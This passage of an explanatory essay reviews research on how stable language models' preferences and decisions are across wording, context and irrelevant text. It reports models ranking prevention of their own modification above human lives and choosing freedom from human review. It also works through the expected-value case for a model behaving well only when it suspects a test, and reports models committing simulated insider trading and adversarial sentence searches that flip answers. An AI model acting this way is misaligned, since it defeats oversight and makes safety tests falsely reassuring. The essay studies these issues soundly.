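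More recent research examines whether anything like a belief guides models' choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that could be applied to medical decisions. A model would state the probability that each patient is ill and, in a separate conversation, decide whether to treat the same patient. If the stated probability captures everything the model believes about a patient's illness, then among the patients it gave 30%, its decisions shouldn't distinguish those who are actually ill from the rest. If it mostly treats the ones who are ill, it must be using information that the stated number leaves out.

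In a related experiment, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief from a model's many responses about each case, then used it to predict the model's other responses. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. In weak models, stated probabilities were much poorer summaries, and the inferred beliefs were less coherently related to the models' behavior. These results make it useful to talk about capable models' beliefs, but they don't show whether those beliefs would stay the same when an irrelevant sentence is added, or whether truth is their standard in the sense that Hofweber and colleagues require.

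Even if models have beliefs, a decision also depends on how much the decision-maker values each outcome, which the argument from truth doesn't cover. Someone could extend the argument by saying that training a model to serve a lender's aims gives it the function of choosing well by those aims. Norms on the model's preferences would then depend on whose aims it was supposed to serve, since aims, unlike truth, differ between lenders.

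### One agent or many

Coherence norms apply within a single mind. If Anna thinks a loan is too risky and Ben disagrees, neither is incoherent. So before saying that a language model has contradicted itself, we need to know whether the conflicting decisions came from the same agent.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several candidates for the agent. It might be the model in general, meaning its architecture and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. It might also be one piece of hardware that runs the model, or the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Philosophers who write about this tend to favour the last of these. The paper adds two candidates involving the character, or persona, that a model plays, because researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to different characters.

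If the weights are the agent, then approving a loan in one conversation and rejecting it in another means that the agent's decisions conflict. If the character is the agent, they conflict only if the same character made both. A model that writes a burglar's lines and then a judge's in a story hasn't contradicted itself, any more than a novelist has. If each conversation is a separate agent, the two decisions are no more incoherent than two people's differing decisions. Even two runs of an identical prompt would then involve two agents, and a choice rate would describe the process that produces the agents, not the preferences of any one of them.

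Asking a model what "I" refers to won't settle the question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to take "I" to refer to either the weights, the current instance, the whole family of related models, a goal or a preference. If training can install any of these answers, the model's answer is poor evidence about which is correct.

Looking inside the model may help more. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to check whether a model treats statements as true, including falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era. Light ways of getting a model to play a role produced weaker commitment to these falsehoods than deeper training did. This fits the idea that a briefly adopted character is more like a part in a play than a separate believer, though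 the probes may be picking up how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it.

Treating each conversation as one agent doesn't remove every inconsistency either. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's stated beliefs can shift as a conversation or other text accumulates. AIhub's summary of the research, *The malleable mind* (2026), adds that this can happen in ordinary use, without anyone trying to mislead the model. If nothing in the text justified the shift, a single agent has changed its mind without good reason.

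### Preferences in five settings

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the June 2026 study in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, also bears on whether different contexts bring out different agents. The full study gave five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five settings. One setting was a bare question. In the other four, the model had to choose between two options in order to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

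The country experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of settings, for a total of 300 comparisons. They found a detectable difference in 37% of these, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The setting affected choices in 31% of comparisons for the traits with factual answers (democracy and life expectancy) and 40% for the subjective traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so the sensitivity isn't just a weakness of small models.

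The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, including saving a life in various regions, receiving money, curing Alzheimer's disease and preventing the model's own shutdown. Rankings from different settings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank detectably between at least one pair of settings. The researchers also worked out how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest.

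That last figure overstates the typical change, since the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if they differ only by chance. Estimates from two settings usually differed by a factor of about 1.55. Some rankings still reversed strikingly between settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other settings.

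The paper interprets these results as evidence that a model has a different stance for each context instead of a single set of values. The correlation of 0.96 doesn't refute this, because two people with different values would also agree that nuclear war is worse than owing a dollar. But one writer who adapts to her audience could produce the same pattern. Someone drafting a vlog for a client may call a country cool because the client's viewers would, even if she doesn't think so. The researchers say they haven't separated changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured the Global South more in the vlog and the Global North more when asked the bare question. This could be because they share a sense of audience or because they were trained on similar text.

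### One product

If each conversation were a separate agent, that would answer the complaint about coherence, but the argument from reasons would still apply. If an applicant's finances clearly favour approval, an agent that rejects her is wrong, whatever other agents decide. Similarly, two doctors who reach opposite diagnoses from the same clear X-ray can't both be right, although neither has contradicted herself.

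Users also rely on a model as a single product. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a small business with two sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. (The post calls the leads equal in expected value, but A is worth $240 on average and B $280.) A model recommends calling A first, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on B. The post reports this pattern in an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Telling the business that it consulted two agents would not help it, because it paid for advice it can act on.

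People already expect organisations to be consistent. Even if each official in a tax office is coherent, taxpayers with identical returns can complain about the office if one official allows a deduction and another refuses it.

This suggests a reason to want stability that doesn't depend on whether models have minds. A kitchen scale whose reading changes with the color of the bowl is faulty because people use it to weigh things, even though norms of rationality don't apply to scales. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) take this approach to AI systems in general. They argue that people can assess whether a system is trustworthy without first deciding whether it is a person, and they include stability across contexts among the traits to measure.

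On this view, the reasons that matter can be the user's. When a bank adopts a model's verdict on a loan, the bank makes the decision, and its managers are certainly subject to norms of rationality. If an irrelevant sentence determines the verdict, the managers are letting it determine their decision. The argument from reasons then applies to them even if norms of rationality don't apply to the model.

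This approach limits the demand for consistency to cases where the model's purpose requires it. A novelist who uses a model to invent characters may want it to change its opinions with every prompt. But for loans, refunds and medical advice, the purpose is clear enough to justify the demand. Even then, a faulty tool does not deserve blame in the way that an irrational person might.

Developers' published expectations also combine flexibility with consistency. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude may adapt its tone to the setting but that its values should stay the same. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec says that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it, and that a model shouldn't change its position merely to agree with someone. Neither expectation depends on the model having beliefs in the philosophers'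 sense. Anthropic's constitution also makes a different kind of demand, that Claude behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented scenarios to see what it would do. The scenarios often contain clues that they are invented, such as a company with an implausible name. These clues are relevant to the model's decision because they change the probability that an action will cause harm. Deleting the records of a company that doesn't exist, for example, harms no one. A model can therefore respond to the clues and still be stable, but developers want it to act as it would if the scenario were real.

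Suppose a model maintains a database and can save an hour by skipping a backup. The hour is worth 1 unit, in a test or not. If the situation is real, skipping the backup has an expected cost of 100 units. If *q* is the probability that the situation is real, then

EU(skip) − EU(back up) = 1 − 100*q*

Backing up is better whenever *q* is above 1%. A model that is 95% sure it is in a test should therefore still make the backup, because skipping it has an expected loss of 4 units. Anthropic's constitution advises this kind of caution when it tells Claude to act as if the consequences may be real. But if the clues are so strong that *q* falls to 0.1%, skipping the backup is better by 0.9 units. Developers still want the backup in that case, but expected utility no longer supports making it.

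The conflict is sharper if a model has aims that its developers would reject. Suppose it gains 10 units by doing something forbidden in real use but loses 50 by doing it in a test, because the developers notice and retrain it. If *q* is the probability it assigns to the situation being real, the forbidden act has an expected value of 10*q* − 50(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above five-sixths. The model would therefore behave well whenever it suspected a test and badly once it was confident that the situation was real. It would break no axiom by doing so, and given its aims, it would be a mistake to ignore clues about whether it was being tested.

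The demand that a model behave the same way whether or not it is being tested rests on the purpose of testing. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that any test is useful only while its scores reflect the trait it is meant to measure rather than adaptation to the test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results will falsely reassure people about how it behaves the rest of the time.

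This could fit into expected utility if the model also valued letting developers see how it really behaves. Let *V* be that value, and suppose that skipping the backup in a test forfeits it. The difference becomes 1 − 100*q* − *V*(1 − *q*), and if *V* is greater than 1, backing up is better at every value of *q*. But expected utility theory doesn't require a model to value what its developers learn. That value has to be justified by the developers' responsibility for what they release and by the ordinary objection to misleading people.

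People accept a similar demand in a fire drill. Staff know that nothing is burning, but they walk down the stairs anyway because the drill is meant to test whether they could get out in a real fire. They don't have to pretend there is a fire. A model can likewise report a suspected test and still make the backup.

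## How stable recent models are, and what the measurements can show

A sentence about a picnic may hint at something relevant, and a phrase such as "enforcing the lease" may draw attention to one of two conflicting values. It may therefore be excusable for a model to change its decision when such words are added, but not for it to change its answer to an exam question with one right answer because of random letters.

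### Meaningless text

Zhang and colleagues tested this with made-up words, each a random string of three to eight letters, after discarding any too close to real English. They put 10,000 tokens of these words before questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Eight models answered each question repeatedly with and without the nonsense, which came in ten versions. The models answered without reasoning first, or with as little as their settings allowed.

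*Instability* is the average size of Δᵢ, the change in a model's share of correct answers on question *i* when the nonsense is added. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss on the tenth of questions where accuracy falls furthest. Suppose the nonsense lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% on one of ten questions, raises it from 10% to 90% on another, and does not affect the other eight. The model's average accuracy is unchanged, but its instability is 16 points and its worst-tail degradation is 80 points.

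The real results were similar but milder. The table gives them for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The first column of figures is in percent and the others are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
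| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The highest figures came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's instability there was 13.6 points, and Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that answered without any reasoning. Its instability never exceeded 4.9 points on any benchmark, and its loss on the worst tenth never exceeded 12.2. (The nonsense also raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points. A right answer that depends on several pages of random letters is right by luck, so this counts as instability too.)

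These figures exclude the loss that chance would produce. This correction matters more for the worst tenth of questions than for the average, because the questions with the biggest losses will include some where the model was merely unlucky in the second set of runs. GPT-5.4's raw loss on its worst tenth was 36.8 points. Zhang and colleagues estimated by resampling that chance accounted for 10.6 of these, which leaves the 26.2 in the table.

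They also checked the correction by using half the runs to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure the loss, since bad luck in one half shouldn't recur in the other. This gave a loss of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, and a larger loss than the first method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. So the losses in the table are probably a little too low.

The measures also miss some instability. Δᵢ is an average over all ten texts, so if one nonsense text makes a model more accurate on a question and another makes it less accurate, the two effects cancel. The measures also don't detect a switch from one wrong answer to another.

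The affected questions differed almost entirely from one model to the next. The correlation between two models' changes was zero on average, although each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between halves of its MMLU-Pro runs. An evaluator therefore can't protect one model with a list of questions that were fragile for another.

Three other models rated the questions for ambiguity, but their ratings didn't predict which answers GPT-5.4 would change. This counts against the idea that the nonsense only settled questions that had no definite answer. GPT-5.4's own uncertainty was more predictive. Its accuracy changed more on questions it had already answered inconsistently, though nothing predicted whether it would improve or worsen. We should expect this if irrelevant text most easily reverses nearly tied decisions.

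### Ordinary sentences

Xu and colleagues tested Jev and three similar systems by adding fluent sentences, which are more likely to appear in real inputs than thousands of random letters. The questions covered general knowledge, law, social reasoning and the choice of software tools. The researchers took decisions that each system had got right and made up to 64 attempts per decision to find a short addition that would move the system to one particular wrong answer. They succeeded for 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions and 73.2% of the most vulnerable system's. High initial confidence gave only limited protection. When a system had first given the right answer a probability of at least 0.9, they succeeded for between 45.5% and 67.3% of decisions, depending on the system.

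Three people then assessed each of 250 successful additions. By majority vote, 91.6% of the additions read naturally, left the right answer unchanged and gave no decisive evidence for another answer. Meeting these criteria is slightly weaker than being irrelevant, because the rules allowed an addition to introduce a relevant fact if it didn't change the right answer. A sensible decision-maker might therefore have become a little less confident after reading some of these additions, like the doctor who learns that one mild symptom has eased, but it should have kept its answer.

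The success rates describe a deliberate search, and ordinary sentences are much less dangerous. When Xu and colleagues added a single sentence that they had generated without any wrong answer in mind, it moved only 2.2% of Jev's decisions to the wrong answer they were counting, and 8.4% for the most sensitive system. (Switches to other wrong answers didn't count, so the total number of errors may have been higher.)

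Even low rates add up for someone who can keep trying. If each sentence had an independent 2.2% chance of changing a decision, a person who tried 64 of them would succeed 76% of the time. (Real decisions differ in how fragile they are, which would lower that figure.)

These results may not carry over to large chatbots. All four systems choose from a fixed list without reasoning first, and three of them are very small, with at most 1.7 billion weights.

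Rewording can have large effects on bigger models too, even when nobody searches for the most effective wording. In an insider-trading test, seven models from 2025 or earlier each managed share trading for a simulated company close to bankruptcy, and received an illegal tip that could save it. The test included 36 variations on the original scenario, with different names, punctuation or phrasing, and 300 runs of each. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43.0% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 percentage points between two sets of 300 runs. Insider trading is illegal whatever the company is called, even if a name might hint at the firm's character. Three of the models never broke the law under one wording but broke it in at least 70% of runs under another.

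GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. That is stable and correct, but it is weaker evidence than about 11,000 runs per model would suggest. Wording affects the decision much more than randomness in the model's output does, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of wordings tested, which was only 37, including the original. If 8% of similar rewordings would lead a model to break the law, a random sample of 37 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

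### Whether capability helps

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally more stable. They asked models to choose between a gamble, with an even chance of winning 20 tokens (points in a game, not pieces of text) or nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. From these choices they estimated each model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a model that chooses only by average value has an estimate of about 9.5. A lower estimate means that the model is cautious.

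The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Over the same period, the order of the options and the format of the answer came to matter less, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions.

The researchers tested four current models more thoroughly, with 37 rewordings of the gamble and 31 added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer. Even without the most variable fifth of the results, each kind of change could shift Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 0.9 tokens. Showing it all the sure amounts together, instead of one at a time, shifted it by about 1.5 tokens. The only noticeable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash came from the answer format, which shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent by about 0.2 tokens. These figures are spreads, so Opus 5's larger ones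 mean it was less stable than the others, although the paper's text describes it as much more stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate, and half of 20 is 10 however the question is phrased. On this account, a steady answer shows that a model can do the sum and relies on the result, and may not reflect a settled attitude to risk. Earlier models came closer to the average when they could see all the sure amounts at once or write out their reasoning, either of which would make the sum easier.

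To test the idea, the researchers looked at realistic cases in which models didn't simply follow the average. In three cases, the bad outcome was just less of something, such as revenue, and changes to the prompt shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. In three matched cases, the bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, and the shifts were only 0.01 to 0.06. Models departed from the average to the same extent in both groups, so calculating the average can't be the only way they reach stable answers. The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are stable when a single norm clearly governs the case, and less stable when nothing in the prompt settles whether to aim for the most or to show restraint.

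This fits the view that wording often decides a choice when a model's values don't. But there are only six cases, and some of the wavering wasn't a fault. In some scenarios, most of the shift came from adding a sentence that gave the model the goal of maximising a certain quantity. A stated goal is relevant context because it changes how much each outcome is worth, so the model should respond to it.

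*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides some further support. It tests whether models know when to check with a user before acting, for example whether to delete a file straight away or ask for permission. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, how often a model chose to act varied by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for gpt-oss-20b. Three models, which didn't include the most changeable ones, were also tested on cases where a written policy determined the right decision. They averaged between 97.3% and 100% accuracy, and rewording the facts made little difference. If this holds more widely, a company could prevent a good deal of instability by writing down what it wants.

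Reasoning before answering also helps, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. On questions that tested recall of facts, the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation more easily than it can retrieve a missing fact. GPT-5.4 became much more stable with a little reasoning, but raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce its loss on the worst tenth any further. At high effort, it made few arithmetic mistakes but still sometimes solved a different problem from the one it was given.

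But a more accurate model isn't always more stable. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B answered 58.5% of questions correctly on an older exam before its final stages of training and 78.5% afterwards, but its loss on the worst tenth after reading nonsense also grew, from 24.5 points to 40.7. Zhang and colleagues saw smaller increases in another family of models.

### A shopper's treat

An experiment on shopping most directly challenges the idea that more capable models are more stable. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife, in 140,000 trials. Before each choice, the model read a remark about the shopper. In one pair of remarks, the first said that the shopper had just earned a small reward and wanted a treat, and the second said that the shopper was making an ordinary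 practical purchase. Across all the pairs, the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after the indulgent remark.

Size and reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. It was about three times as large in Gemma 3 27B as in the 4B version, but the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Letting the four Qwen models reason first increased the effect in two and didn't reduce it in the other two. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than Qwen 3 32B.

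However, most of these remarks give the model a reason to change its choice. Someone who wants a treat has a reason to buy the better jam, and a good assistant should take it into account. The remark closest to being irrelevant is whether the shopper pays with a gift card or from a bank account, since she keeps any unspent balance either way. Mentioning the gift card had the smallest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the treat. Sun and colleagues mention that models may be inferring what the shopper wants, and that this might explain why the most advanced models responded most.

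This explanation probably doesn't cover everything. If a model inferred that the shopper cared more about quality and less about price, improvements in quality should have affected its choices more and price increases should have affected them less. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and remark. Usually, the indulgent remark made the model choose the premium product more often without making it weigh quality and price as such a shopper would.

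In a further test, the researchers put eight example questions about other products before a question with no remark. Models chose the premium product 74% of the time when all eight examples contained indulgent remarks, compared with 49% when all eight were practical. The examples might be evidence of the shopper's taste, but much weaker evidence than a remark about the purchase itself. Researchers could adapt Leong and colleagues' basketball experiment to find out how much of the effect was inference.

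### Models that are too steady

A model can also fail by ignoring things that should matter. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models respond to the size of the stakes. They offered gambles with an even chance of paying 50% below or 50% above the average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no caution at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% below the average to avoid the gamble. This discount rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. For two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, the guaranteed amount they would accept stayed within 4% of the average at every stake.

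Those two models were the most consistent, but they weren't necessarily the most sensible. Suppose the money is for someone who has $100,000, and that each extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, in inverse proportion to her wealth. She should be willing to take about $8.7 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, which is 13% below the average. But for an even chance of $5 or $15, she should give up only a tiny fraction of a cent, because a few dollars hardly change her wealth. By this standard, caution should grow with the stakes, as it did in GPT-5.6 Sol. What is hard to justify is Claude Sonnet 5's willingness to settle for about $9 at the bottom of the range. (For a large company, for which $10 million is a small sum, the two steady models may have the right policy.)

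So a change in caution as the stakes rise doesn't count against a model's stability, but it makes the model harder to test. Someone who tests a model with $1,000 and then trusts it with a pension fund will probably find it more cautious than the test suggested.

The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. The table gives the certainty equivalents for the gamble that averages 10 tokens. A value of about 9.5 is neutral, and lower values mean more caution.

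| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models that distinguished between recipients took fewer risks for a person than for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no clear distinction. Who bears a risk is relevant, since many people dislike risk and may not want an assistant to gamble on their behalf. But GPT-5.6 Sol was not necessarily at fault. Even when each token was worth $10 to the person, she could win at most $200, and the woman with $100,000 should give up only about five cents to avoid that gamble.

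A scenario about oversight gives better evidence that a model can be too steady. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to imagine choosing between two sets of rules for their own work. One let them make a guaranteed number of decisions in every 100 without human review. The other gave an even chance of 80 or 10, with 10 applying if errors triggered a safety review. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. They treated freedom from review like money, although making more decisions without supervision doesn't necessarily do more good.

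Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 instead, explaining that oversight catches errors the model can't always detect itself, though a model's explanation may not be its real reason. It was also strongly cautious in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, while the other models were close to neutral in most of them. So the model that responded most to differences between situations also changed its choices most when only the wording changed. A model that weighs many considerations may have more that can change its decision, but results from one model aren't enough to establish whether the two tendencies usually go together.

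Models can respond to their situation and still differ consistently from each other. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, the model rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold, so the researchers could compare how boldly different models acted when they rated the risk the same.

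Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The researchers left it out after seeing the results, which usually makes a pattern look stronger than it is. But three random orderings of five models would all agree only once in 14,400 times, and being free to drop any one of six models would raise that to at most once in 2,400. This is a weak form of consistency that even critics of consistency could accept, because the order can stay the same while every model becomes more cautious about patients than about drones.

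### Measuring both kinds of sensitivity

An evaluator needs to know whether a model ignores irrelevant details and whether it responds to relevant ones, but most of these experiments measure only one of the two. A test that adds nonsense can't show whether a model ignores important facts, and Sauter and Schirmer's test with morally relevant details had no irrelevant additions for comparison. Pochampally comes closer to measuring both.

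The benchmark has 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one relevant respect, such as whether an action can be undone. For example, a user asks a model to clean up generated files, and the model can either move an image to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Three computer science students judged each scenario. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for a few words associated with risk or missing information. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed between the two scenarios in only nine of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions changed in roughly half to 70%.

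Even a real model can score well on agreement without responding to the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this.

A smaller part of the benchmark varies alarming wording and real consequences separately. One group of four scenarios combines "remove" or "permanently delete" with a disposable cache file or a student's thesis. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the rate of acting without asking, ignoring direction and averaged over the ten models.

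| Action | Effect of the alarming word | Effect of real consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing code | 6 | 94 |
| Changing a calendar | 5 | 33 |
| Cleaning up files | 2 | 28 |
| Posting on social media | 7 | 11 |
| Making a purchase | 10 | 10 |
| Sending an email | 1 | 1 |

The models did very well on this test for code, where they responded to the consequences and the alarming word had almost no effect. For purchases, the word had as much effect as the consequences. For emails, neither had much effect, so a test of the alarming words alone would have made emails look like the models' best result.

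The averages may also hide larger effects, because the word "permanently" made some models more willing to act and others less. The word is also sometimes relevant to the decision. It makes no difference for a disposable file, but someone who permanently deletes a thesis, rather than just removing it, may be unable to get it back.

Testing four versions of each case is better than running two separate tests, because irrelevant text could make a model overlook a relevant fact. A model might protect the thesis when a request is plain but delete it when the request is chatty. If the evaluator tested chattiness only on disposable files and importance only in plain requests, this model would pass both tests. With all four combinations, she can check whether the model treats the thesis differently from a disposable file under both wordings.

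She should then report the two kinds of sensitivity separately, because a single score can't show which model is better. Suppose two models start with the right decision in every case. After an irrelevant change, Model A reverses its decision 2% of the time and Model B 8%. After a change that ought to reverse the decision, A reverses it 10% of the time and B 90%. The table shows how many mistakes each would make in 1,000 cases.

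| Changes that ought to reverse the decision | Model A's mistakes | Model B's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 1,000 | 108 | 82 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 38 | 80 |

Model A is more stable in both rows, but it is the better choice only if decisive changes are rare. The choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Asking an unnecessary question about a cache file wastes a few seconds, while deleting a thesis could destroy years of someone's work.

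Relevant changes are as hard to construct as irrelevant ones. A review of the benchmark found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed at all. Without those pairs, the measured effect of raising the stakes fell from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A strong response to a relevant change isn't always right. When the user hadn't asked for the proposed action, the models became far less willing to take it, but in eight of the 12 cases most of the students still thought it was acceptable.

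Finally, a good result on questions about what to do may not predict what a model does. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them a proposed action. All ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. Several things differed between the two settings, so the cause is unclear. Still, to find out whether an irrelevant sentence will lead a model to take an action, such as deleting a thesis, an evaluator should test the model on a task where it can take that action.
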